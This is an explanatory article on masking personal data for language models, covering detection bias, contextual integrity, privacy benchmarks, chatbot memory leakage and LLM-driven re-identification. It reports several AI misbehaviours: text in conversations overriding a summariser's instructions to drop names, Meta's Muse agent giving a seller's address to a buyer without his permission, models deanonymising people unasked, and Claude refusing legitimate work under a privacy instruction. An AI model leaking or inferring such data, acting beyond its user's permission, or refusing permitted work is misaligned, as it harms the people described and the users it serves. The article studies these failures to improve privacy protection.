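Writing out the text also causes errors and delays. Some models added a name placeholder to a sentence that contained no name, and GPT-4 took almost eight seconds to write 150 tokens. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

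### Whose names get missed?

A detector with good average recall can still miss some people's data much more often than other people's. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) put names into customer-service messages and ran three ready-made masking systems on them. Error rates were highest for names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people.

In a more recent paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 rare, real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. One is Albanir, a Brazilian name that a model could take for Albania. They put the names into short texts that would make sense with either meaning.

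GPT-5 recognised 72% of these rare names as people, compared with 97% of popular American first names. GPT-5-mini recognised 86% of the rare names and almost 100% of the popular ones. For names that resemble minerals, GPT-5 recognised only 12%. An older NER model recognised 83% of the rare names overall, more than most of the large models did. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of the hardest names. The figures therefore show how detectors perform in difficult cases, which people with common names rarely face.

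Large models can also mistake the text they are checking for instructions. Pham and colleagues tested part of Clio, the system Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude without having people read them. Claude summarises each conversation and has instructions to leave out names. When a simulated user asked for a paraphrase and added that an unusual name must stay unchanged, the share of summaries containing the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. Asking to keep the name made no difference for popular names. A token classifier such as Privacy Filter only assigns labels, so it has no instructions for a user's text to override.

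Privacy Filter's recall also varied by language. It ranged from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French across the six languages in PII-Masking-300k, and from 0.801 for Hausa to 0.931 for Portuguese in OpenAI's synthetic tests in 13 other languages. On short sentences with the clue first, recall was 0.956 for English and between 0.715 and 0.821 for 11 other languages. That English figure is higher than the 0.863 in the table above, although both tests had the same number of examples. The model card gives no reason for the difference.

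Uppala found much larger gaps for names in encyclopedic and news text, with an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many names in such text probably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter's category for private people excludes. This may lower the scores in every language, but it doesn't explain why English scored so much higher. Differences in alphabet can't fully explain the gap either, since Italian and Portuguese also use the Latin alphabet and scored 0.05 and 0.07.

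Developers can narrow some of these gaps. Pham and colleagues added one example and a warning about unusual names to the prompt, which raised the share of rare names that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised from 78% to 95%. The example closely resembled the test, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), the best model fine-tuned on 1,000 hospital records found 96% to 99% of identifiers in British, Australian and Canadian styles, but these styles differ from each other much less than English does from Farsi.

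## When is revealing a piece of personal data wrong?

Whether the shop should mask a piece of personal data depends on what the person reading it needs, so even perfect detection wouldn't be enough to decide what to mask. A clerk who is about to call Marta needs her phone number, but a manager counting late deliveries doesn't, even though the number is equally personal in both cases.

Contextual integrity is the best-known theory of when revealing personal data is wrong. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and according to *RedactionBench*, it has become the standard theory in research on privacy and language models.

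### The five parts of a flow

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, because if it did, almost every useful exchange of information would reduce privacy. On her account, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, since patients are supposed to tell doctors such things.

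Revealing personal data violates privacy when it breaks the legitimate norms of the social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Some of these norms are laws. Others are unspoken, like the expectation that people don't ask colleagues what they earn.

A full description of an information flow includes the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the "transmission principle". For example, information may pass in confidence, by sale, with the data subject's consent or under a judge's warrant.

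The terms under which information is shared are easy to overlook. Defenders of street cameras argue that passers-by can already see anyone in a public place. Nissenbaum answers that people in a street can normally see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. She analyzes court records the same way. Putting a paper file online doesn't change its contents, but it lets people who would never have visited the courthouse read it.

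Suppose Marta's employer asks her clinic for her phone number, and the clinic hands it over. The table changes one part of that flow at a time. The last column gives the judgement most people would probably make.

| What changes | Sender | Recipient | Information | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clinic | Marta's employer | Marta's phone number | The recipient asked | No |
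| Recipient | Clinic | Marta | Marta's phone number | The recipient asked | Yes |
| Sender | Public directory | Marta's employer | Marta's phone number | The recipient asked | Yes, if Marta chose to be listed |
| Data subject | Clinic | Marta's employer | The clinic manager's phone number | The recipient asked | Yes, if the manager uses it for work |
| Type | Clinic | Marta's employer | Marta's diagnosis | The recipient asked | No, and the harm is probably greater |
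| Terms | Clinic | Marta's employer | Marta's phone number | Marta asked the clinic to pass it on | Yes |

Five of these flows contain a phone number, and only one of the five is wrong. A filter that goes only by the type of data will either mask the number in all five or let all five through, so it can't stop just the wrong one.

Masking the number wouldn't fully fix the clinic's mistake either. If the message read "Marta Lindqvist can be reached on [PHONE]", her employer would still learn that the clinic knows her.

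Nissenbaum accepts simpler rules where the setting already fixes some of the five parts. The designers of a hospital's records system, for instance, know roughly who the recipients are and what kinds of information they handle. The shop is in a similar position, so it could let complaint clerks see names, phone numbers and delivery problems, but hide illnesses from them unless they affect the remedy. The operator of a general chatbot has a harder job, because the next person to ask for Marta's number could be Marta, her sister or a stalker.

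### Conflicting, changing and unjust norms

People's interests in a flow of personal data often conflict. Nissenbaum proposes judging the flow by considering first the interests of everyone affected, then broader values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the social context, which is the distinctive step. An employer might gain a lot from seeing job applicants' medical records, but patients who expect that may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can also support disclosure against the patient's interests, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to public health officials.

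Nissenbaum's three-step method is a good guide to what people should argue about, but it isn't a formula. She doesn't assign weights to the steps, and she says that a context's purposes are often its most disputed feature. Two careful people can apply her method to the same flow of information and disagree, but a filter still has to either show the text or hide it.

Another objection is that a theory built on existing norms will resist useful change. Nissenbaum calls her approach conservative because it starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, but a new practice can overcome that presumption by doing better on the three steps. At first she compared each new practice with an older one. After audiences raised practices that had no close precedent, she concluded that an evaluator can describe the new flow of information and assess it directly. That helps with a chatbot that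 remembers its users, which shares some features with a friend, a doctor and a filing cabinet but closely matches none of them.

Her reply works less well against slow change. If companies share slightly more data each year, people may come to expect it, and the presumption then protects the new practice.

Established norms can also be unjust. Nissenbaum anticipates the criticism that practices last because they suit powerful people, and answers that her method is as likely as any other to expose "the tyranny of convention". That is more a hope than an argument, although the method's three steps do allow someone to reject an old norm. A model that has only learned which disclosures are customary has no such way to reject an unjust one.

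Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded by her collaborator Anupam Datta, who wants to add a sixth part to the theory: how the information is used. Suppose Marta gives the shop her number for a delivery and the shop later uses it to sell her a warranty. The number hasn't gone to anyone new, but many customers would object.

Inference is harder to handle. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest remarks that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later, a guest at a party says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest is the murderer. A filter that checked each remark separately would find nothing to block.

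### A benchmark with optional answers

*RedactionBench*, from June 2026, tries to build contextual integrity into a test of masking. Researchers at A10 Networks labelled 200 documents by hand, including medical notes, tax forms, emails and server logs. About half started as real documents and the rest are synthetic.

The researchers labelled some items, such as passwords, as mandatory, meaning that a model should mask them no matter who reads the document. Other items are contextual, so masking them may or may not be right. The remaining text is harmless and should stay. In one record about a car, the licence plate is mandatory and the description "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual.

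The benchmark's R-Score is the amount of mandatory data masked, divided by the number of mandatory items plus penalties:

R-Score = mandatory items masked ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for half-masked contextual items + penalties for masking harmless text)

Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A model masks three of them, along with half the characters of a contextual item (a penalty of 0.5) and one harmless word (a penalty of 1). Its score is 3 ÷ (4 + 0.5 + 1), or about 0.55. If it had masked all of the contextual item or none of it, the score would be 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60.

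In most documents, a model that masks every contextual item scores the same as one that masks none. This is fair, since the researchers don't think those cases can be settled from the document alone. But it makes the R-Score mostly a measure of whether a model finds obvious secrets and masks them neatly, and a weak measure of how well it judges context.

The researchers tested 35 model entries, two of which turned out to be the same model.

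| | All 200 documents | 48 documents that people also masked |
|---|---|---|
| Best large general model, with file-editing tools | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| People, majority decision | Not tested | 0.77 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Best GLiNER model | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The large models did better when the researchers presented the task as editing a file than when they simply asked for the personal data. On the smaller set, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and three other large models scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

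These models matched or beat the human score, but that doesn't show that they understand privacy better than people do. The participants weren't experts, and they lost points mainly by masking too much or marking the wrong boundaries. The human score of 0.77 is for a combined answer that used the participants' most common decision for each character, so it isn't an average person's score. It ranged from 0.64 on medical documents to 0.85 on academic ones.

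Another limit for an operator like the shop is that the researchers assume the user may see the whole document and that masking protects it from the AI service. These assumptions fit a filter on prompts, but not a decision about what a clerk may read in an answer.

### Where people disagree

The 85 participants were US residents aged 25 to 65 with at least a bachelor's degree. They saw sections of up to 25 lines, could consult the rest of the document, and masked whatever they thought was sensitive for that type of document.

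They masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text unmasked. The contextual figure isn't an error rate, because those items have no correct answer.

Participants masked 47.7% of contextual items on average. Pairs of participants disagreed on 33% of these items, compared with 18% of mandatory items and 10% of harmless text. If everyone had masked contextual items at random at the average rate, pairs would have disagreed about half the time, so people did share views about some of these items. But their habits also differed widely, with some masking nearly all contextual items and others hardly any.

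Any automatic rule for contextual items will therefore go against many people's preferences. Training a detector on the majority's choices doesn't avoid this, since it makes the majority's preference the default for everyone. The participants were also deciding about strangers' documents, and the people described in those documents might have chosen differently.

Some of the disagreement might disappear if people knew more about the flow. *RedactionBench* presents each document without a user's request or a conversation, so readers must imagine who will see it and why. Nissenbaum cites survey experiments in which people interpreted the same information practice differently when its description omitted some of the five parts. Repeating the masking study with a named recipient and purpose would show how much disagreement remains. Until someone does that, operators have good reason to write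 separate rules for separate audiences and to have a person review disputed cases when the stakes are high.

### Do models keep secrets when they act?

An AI agent, which uses tools such as email on a user's behalf, often has to decide, with no one checking, whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2024), by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark based on contextual integrity. One of its tasks is to summarise a meeting for someone who missed the part where colleagues discussed a secret. In these early tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT often revealed information that people would have kept private.

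PrivacyLens, a benchmark Shao, Li and colleagues published the same year, compared models' answers about privacy with their behaviour. Models often answered correctly that a detail should stay private, but then included it in an email or message when carrying out a user's instructions. An operator who tests an agent only by asking it questions could miss this.

CIMemories, a 2026 benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tests agents that remember their users. It gives a model a long profile of an invented person and a series of tasks. A detail such as a diagnosis may be necessary for one task, like writing to a doctor, and inappropriate for another, like writing to a landlord. The more tasks a model did for the same person, the more details it wrongly revealed at least once. Models that revealed less also tended to leave out details the task needed.

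Training can help models withhold inappropriate details. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan and colleagues had models reason about which details a task called for before answering, and rewarded answers for including the necessary details and penalised them for including inappropriate ones. The trained models disclosed less inappropriate information and still did their tasks about as well, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark. But someone has to decide in advance which details are appropriate, so training can't settle cases on which people disagree.

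### What five AI products remembered

Earlier studies of memory and privacy mostly used purpose-built systems. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) instead tested the commercial products ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details ranging from phone numbers to illnesses and criminal records. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer would probably come from the account's memory rather than a guess. In June and July 2026, they revealed these details to free accounts while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting emails. In another version, they pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this", as a forwarded email might. They then started new conversations and tried to get the details back by asking directly and by using tasks or urgent scenarios that called for them.

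After the ordinary requests, ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%. The pasted text raised Copilot's share from 40% to 65%. Direct questions revealed more than the products' own memory pages did. The gap averaged 21 percentage points after the ordinary requests. A user who checks the memory page may therefore not know what an agent could disclose.

Two days after the chats and memories were deleted, ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 27% of responses to direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Some details, such as whether a person drinks, are easy to guess, so a few of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

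In most of these tests, the agent gave account holders their own personal data. This is usually appropriate, as when the clinic gives Marta her own number. It becomes a problem if someone else uses the account or an attacker gets into it. Jarin and colleagues count these disclosures as leakage, but a perfect score on that measure would make memory useless.

The email test is more worrying because the recipient was a third party. The researchers ran it only on Gemini, since the other products didn't send emails on their own. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation, and so must have come from memory. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 details (71%) leaked at least once. The leaked details included a home address, a mother's maiden name, immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage.

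This test shows that Gemini could send remembered secrets to other people, but not that a third of ordinary emails contain one. The researchers first pasted in text with memory cues, and they assumed prompts that would trigger a disclosure, whether by accident or through an attack. They also counted every remembered detail that reached the recipient, without judging whether each was appropriate to share. A home address is appropriate in an email to a courier, but the miscarriage almost certainly isn't.

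In the tests that used tasks, scenarios and urgent requests, the agents withheld the requested detail in about 70% of responses while their memories were intact, sometimes without citing privacy. They protected some types of data much better than others. Refusals were most common for identifiers such as names and passport numbers, at 31.3%, and rare for preferences, at 4.8%. The "preferences" category includes favourite foods but also sexual preferences, which are a special category of data under the GDPR.

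Similarly, Gemini's emails leaked only 10% of identifiers but almost everything in several other categories. The agents seem to have protected the items on a typical PII list, even from the account holder, and shared the rest with much less regard for who would receive it.

### An address sent to a buyer

In a similar case outside a test, Meta's personal agent Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, 2026). The seller had entered the address as the pickup location but told the Guardian that he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers (Bot Mutiny, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address*, 2026).

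Muse took away the seller's usual control over which buyer gets his address and when. The recipient and the type of data were normal, since sellers often give buyers their addresses. A filter that masked every address would have protected this seller but made pickups impossible. If Muse had asked him before sending the address, he could have refused this buyer and still used the agent to sell to others.

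Asking the user works in this case because the address was his own. If he had been away and Muse had offered to send the buyer a neighbour's phone number so that the neighbour could hand over the item, his approval wouldn't have meant that the neighbour agreed.

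## What does masking remove, and what does it leave exposed?

The form of a mask determines how useful the text remains to a clerk or a model, but whether someone can still identify the person it describes depends mostly on the surrounding words.

### What each kind of mask keeps

The table masks "Marta Lindqvist, phone 555-0142" in five ways.

| Mask | Result | What a reader can still tell |
|---|---|---|
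| Generic mark | [REDACTED], phone [REDACTED] | Something is missing |
| Typed placeholder | [PERSON], phone [PHONE] | What kind of data is missing |
| Numbered placeholder | [PERSON_1], phone [PHONE_1] | The kind of data, and which mentions belong together |
| Partial mask | M. L., phone ***-0142 | Part of the value |
| Hash | 9f3a61, phone c07be2 | Which mentions belong together, even across documents |

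The differences matter most when a text mentions more than one person. Suppose the shop has this note on file:

> Marta Lindqvist says Ines Pryce kept the parcel. Pryce says Lindqvist collected it on Friday. Lindqvist wants a refund.

With a generic mark it becomes:

> [REDACTED] says [REDACTED] kept the parcel. [REDACTED] says [REDACTED] collected it on Friday. [REDACTED] wants a refund.

An assistant can't tell from this which of the two wants the refund, or even that there are only two people. Typed placeholders would show only that all five gaps are people. Numbered placeholders keep the dispute readable:

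> [PERSON_1] says [PERSON_2] kept the parcel. [PERSON_2] says [PERSON_1] collected it on Friday. [PERSON_1] wants a refund.

The software has to recognise "Marta Lindqvist" and "Lindqvist" as the same person to number the placeholders correctly. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a tool that compares surnames, first names, initials and gender, and gives any ambiguous mention its own placeholder. The tool may therefore give one person two placeholders, which is usually less harmful than giving two people the same one.

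Partial masks let a customer confirm "the card ending in 1111" without showing the whole number. They protect much less against someone who has a list to compare them with. If a shop has 5,000 customers and the last four digits of their phone numbers are random, the chance that no one else shares a given customer's last four digits is (9,999/10,000)^4,999, or about 61%. In that case, anyone with the shop's list of phone numbers can identify the customer from those four digits.

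A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length string. The same value always produces the same string, and the string can't be directly reversed. But there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

### Putting the real values back

LiteLLM can restore the real values in a model's answer, but the placeholders in its tutorial aren't numbered. That works for a message from one person, but in a dispute between two people, [PERSON] in the answer could refer to either.

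Restoration also fails if the model alters or drops a placeholder. Beskorovainyi had two small models write a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 synthetic documents in UK English and 190 in Russian. In English, one placeholder failed in 760 answers. In Russian, the software correctly restored about 95% of name placeholders, but about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Russian surnames change their endings with the grammar of the sentence, and the software often chose the wrong ending.

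One of the models also wrote 106 placeholders that the software had never issued, such as [ORG_2] for an organisation that the document didn't name. The operator has no stored value for these, so the reader sees the raw placeholder.

### Masking an answer that arrives in pieces

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Marta's number might arrive as "555-0" in one chunk and "142" in the next, and a filter that checks each chunk separately wouldn't recognise either as a phone number. The filter therefore has to hold text back until it can check the chunks together.

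The gateway in API7's *PII Detection and Redaction* holds back the whole answer, masks it and then releases it. This catches split numbers, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished. The gateway's buffer is limited by default to 262,144 bytes, or roughly 40,000 words of English. The gateway drops longer answers by default, but an operator can have it release them unchecked, which lets users get around the filter by asking for a very long answer.

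An operator could instead delay the output by only a few words. That may be enough to catch a card number, but detectors such as Privacy Filter also use clues that come after an item. The shorter the delay, the more often a number will appear on screen before the filter has processed the clue that follows it.

### How much worse do the answers get?

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 the same 6,210 questions with and without masking. They masked values with numbered placeholders and restored the originals in each answer before scoring it. The table shows results for the two strongest models.

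| Task | GPT-4o mini, unmasked → masked | Qwen2.5-72B, unmasked → masked |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from supplied documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| Academic and professional questions | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| Medical questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| Following complex instructions | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| English to German translation | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
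| Questions about misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

The worst result is for answering from supplied documents, as an office assistant does when it searches a shop's files. The amount of masking doesn't explain this. The reasoning problems averaged 67 masked mentions, close to the 79 in the document questions, yet their scores hardly changed. A puzzle about who did what stays much the same when numbers replace the people's names.

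Some of the drop in scores came from masking words that aren't personal data. In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders, and the model chose the wrong answer. An organization that masks only personal data should see a smaller drop.

Masking can also cause errors even when detection is perfect, because numbered placeholders show whether two values are the same but not their size or order. One question gave yesterday's and today's price of a euro in dollars and asked what had happened to the currency. With both prices masked, the model couldn't tell which was larger, and it got the direction of the change wrong. Similarly, a clerk handling a complaint about lateness can't tell how late a parcel was from reading that it was due on [DATE_1] and came on [DATE_2].

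The choice of mask greatly affected scores on the reasoning problems. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with typed ones and 0.52 with a generic mark. Telling the model that the prompt was anonymised made no consistent difference. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order for assistants with long-term memory. Typed, numbered placeholders kept the loss of usefulness within 1.6%, while untyped placeholders did worse and asterisks did worst.

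Masking does much less harm to sorting texts into categories. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using case documents that contained 86 private items on average. The best model scored 0.86 on unmasked text, 0.86 with typed placeholders and 0.84 with a generic mark. So a manager who only wants to count complaints about late deliveries probably loses little by masking the personal data in them.

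Placeholders can also break software that later processes the masked text. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), placeholders only slightly lowered a model's score for classifying the sections of medical records, from 0.75 to 0.71. But a name-detection program stopped finding names because it didn't recognize [PERSON] as one. Surrogates largely avoid this problem.

Masking occasionally improves answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant that used old tickets to answer questions. Before the tickets were masked, the assistant sometimes copied a previous applicant's details into its answer. With placeholders in the tickets, it wrote a template for the user to fill in, and its answers improved.

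### Masking less, or masking later

An operator can limit the loss of usefulness by masking only what the question doesn't need. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a candidate suits a research job, where the model needs the candidate's education but not the phone number. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers to masked and unmasked versions of 200 personal descriptions. Masking everything gave a usefulness score of 0.52, where 1 is the unmasked result. Masking only the unneeded items gave 0.89 and still hid 83% of the personal data.

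Deciding which personal details are needed to answer a question is harder than finding them. GPT-4o's F1 score for deciding was 0.63 with a simple prompt and 0.72 with the best one, compared with 0.95 for people. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may do better.

The operator must also choose whether to mask the documents an assistant searches or only its finished answer. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, tried both on 800 news articles, emails and court cases, deleting whatever Presidio detected. On a scale from 0 to 100, leakage across the three collections was 8, 31 and 40 with the documents masked, and 23, 38 and 57 with the answer masked.

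Masking the documents made the model word its summaries very differently, but their similarity in meaning to the unmasked summaries was 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for masked answers. That is a small loss in similarity for less leakage. When typed placeholders were used instead of deletion, masking the answers leaked less than masking the documents on two of the three collections. Those leakage scores are hard to interpret because the model that judged leakage was instructed to count placeholders too.

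### What the detector misses

Most obviously, masking leaves exposed whatever the detector misses. Beskorovainyi's synthetic documents contained 26 to 30 items each, and the best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the UK documents and 61% of the Russian ones. Typing errors and odd formats that he added on purpose explain part of this, but the figures were still 38% and 41% for documents without them. His own tool left a value visible in fewer than 1% of documents, but he had developed it on documents from the same generator.

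The agency in *RAGAL* masked 64,701 items in one pass and found no remaining items of the kinds it had searched for. The assistant then reproduced a technician's full name in response to a tester's question. The masking software had a list of usernames, but the list didn't cover full names in ordinary sentences.

### Identifying people from ordinary details

Even with every name and number masked, the remaining details can identify a person. In a classic study, Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (recounted in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Many people share any one of these details, but few share all three. If a hospital record without a name contains all three, someone can match it with a list that has names, such as a voter roll.

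A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 8,000 people live in one ZIP code. People under 80 have 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance that none of a resident's 7,999 neighbours shares theirs is (1 − 1/58,400)^7,999, or about 87%. The close agreement is partly luck, since real ZIP codes vary in size and some ages are more common than others.

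The masked summary of Marta's complaint contains a similar combination. It still refers to a Florence mini-fridge that came four days late. Anyone who can search the shop's orders can look for such a delivery and, if there was only one, identify Marta.

*RAT-Bench* (2026) tests anonymisation tools by having a model infer facts from the masked text. It then uses US census data to estimate whether those facts would identify someone, rather than only counting the items the tools missed.

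### How language models make it cheaper

Matching people this way used to take an expert's time or a custom program, so most people weren't worth matching. Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent with web search to do it for $1 to $4 per person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on several kinds of data.

| Text | People identified | Conditions |
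|---|---|---|
| Posts on Hacker News, a technology forum (Lermen and colleagues) | 226 of 338 | 25 wrong names. The researchers removed direct identifiers from accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to LinkedIn |
| Redacted interviews with scientists (Lermen and colleagues) | 9 of 33 | 2 wrong names. All 33 had discussed their past research, and the researchers checked matches by hand |
| Interviews from the same collection (Ko and colleagues) | 6 | The researchers confirmed matches from public evidence |
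| AOL search histories from 2006 (Ko and colleagues) | 10 of 40 | The researchers picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests |
| Masked ChatGPT conversations (Ko and colleagues) | 1 person, from 30 conversations | The logs came from a group of at most 12 people |

These results don't estimate the risk to an average person. The Hacker News users had made no effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these users' profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can't show how often such identification happens in practice. The interview result is the most worrying, because Anthropic had redacted the interviews to protect the participants before publishing them.

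A test with old Netflix ratings allows a fairer comparison with earlier methods. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few slightly inaccurate film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous users they came from. With two ratings, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a well-known method from 2008. Claude 4.5 scored 53%. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the old method both reached about 99%. So GPT-5's advantage was that it needed less information and no program written for the task.

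The risk of re-identification depends heavily on the amount of text. When Lermen and colleagues matched two sets of film comments by the same Reddit users, they found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of the matches correct. One masked complaint is therefore probably much safer than a customer's whole history. Using the same number or hash for Marta in every document helps the shop follow her case, but has the drawback of linking all her details.

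An assistant can identify people even when nobody asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small synthetic tables, one of them anonymous, with one person in both. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 named the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% and 0%, though the models completed the task somewhat less often. When the user asked about a named person, the instruction also stopped almost all identification, but Claude's task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work.

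### What masking can still claim

Masking works best for values that are dangerous by themselves. A thief can use a card number without knowing whose it is, but once the number is replaced with [CARD], identifying the owner doesn't reveal it. *DP-MemView* (2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, tested whether an observer could tell from a conversation which of two versions of a user's memory the assistant had. When identical placeholders replaced the details that differed, the observer did no better than chance, but the assistant also couldn't use those details to help the user.

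A diagnosis does harm mainly when someone connects it to a person. Masking Marta's name breaks that connection for a stranger who sees one complaint and doesn't investigate. It offers little protection against a colleague with access to the orders, and less than it used to against anyone willing to spend a few dollars on a search. So the shop should keep restricting who can read masked complaints and how long it stores them, whether or not the law counts them as anonymous.

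It helps to mask the sensitive fact as well as the name. If the summary omits Marta's illness and her medicine, someone who works out that she is the customer learns only that her fridge came late.

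## Does rewriting protect people better than masking?

Rewriting can protect people better than masking because it can change the ordinary details that identify them, as well as their names and numbers. But the new text may be false, with no sign that it was changed. Masking mostly avoids this risk.

The table shows rewrites of one invented sentence: "Marta Lindqvist says the Florence mini-fridge for her insulin came four days late." The last two rows illustrate differential privacy, which adds random noise to the rewriting.

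| Method | Result | What a reader could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | [PERSON_1] says the Florence mini-fridge for her insulin came four days late. | She almost certainly has diabetes, and anyone with the shop's orders can probably find her |
| Surrogate | Karin Holm says the Florence mini-fridge for her insulin came four days late. | The same, except that the reader also believes a false name |
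| Model rewriting, one round | A customer says a small fridge for her medicine came several days late. | She takes medicine that has to stay cold, and the orders may leave several candidates |
| Model rewriting, several rounds | A customer says an appliance came late. | Almost nothing about her, but also nothing about why the delay mattered |
| Little noise | Maria Lindgren says the Florence mini-bar for her insulin came five days late. | She almost certainly has diabetes, and her real name may be similar |
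| Heavy noise | The station staff were friendly about the second ticket. | Nothing about her or her complaint |

### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

The surrogate in the table hides no more than the mask does, but it protects people better when the detector misses something. KP Researcher Profiles, a directory of medical researchers, describes a clinical note in which software has masked a patient's name and age but missed the name of his son, Doug. Among the masks, "Doug" is obviously real. If the software had replaced the patient's name with an invented one, such as Peter Walsh, a reader couldn't tell whether "Doug" was real or invented too.

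Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends it for medical records because it gives whoever releases them "plausible deniability" about any specific record.

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) tested surrogates on 81 clinical notes with three expert readers. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the identifiers that the software had missed. A detector with 94% recall misses 6 of every 100 identifiers. If surrogates conceal 90% of those, only 0.6 stay exposed, equivalent to 99.4% recall. The researchers called for larger tests before anyone relied on this.

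*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a "parrot attack" on this method, in which the attacker copies the defender's process. The attacker labels everything that looks like an identifier in half of the released notes, trains a detector on those labels and runs it on the other half. The new detector tends to miss the same identifiers as the original, so a name it leaves unmarked is probably real.

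In a test on 800 clinic notes, an attacker picked out 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%) this way, but also picked out 191 surrogates, so almost half of the guesses were wrong. With a detector that has 94% recall, an attack this successful would cut the effective rate from 99.4% to about 96%, which is still better than the 94% when every missed identifier is left visible.

A simpler weakness is that consistent surrogates can expose a name the detector misses. Most tools give a patient the same surrogate throughout a document, so if "Sandy" becomes "Sara" five times and the detector misses the sixth mention, the real name stands out. Osborne and colleagues therefore vary the surrogate, with an even chance at each new mention of repeating the last one or drawing a new one. This might produce Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria, and a missed "Sandy" in that list would look like another surrogate.

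In simulations on real hospital notes, using varied surrogates cut the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1% when the detector missed one identifier in 1,000. With a much less accurate detector, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. These figures depend on counting a document with varied surrogates as a leak only if the real value appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. Osborne and colleagues did not test the method against parrot attacks or language models.

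Varying the names suits records that software will analyse. Modern models extracted information from the altered notes about as well as from the originals. But varying the names would be useless to the shop's clerk, because a complaint from one customer would seem to be about three.

Surrogates also have to look like the values they replace. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a hospital system that uses them routinely and matches replacement names to the patient's gender but not ethnicity. If the system misses a Vietnamese name, that name could stand out in a note where the patient's relatives all have English surrogate names.

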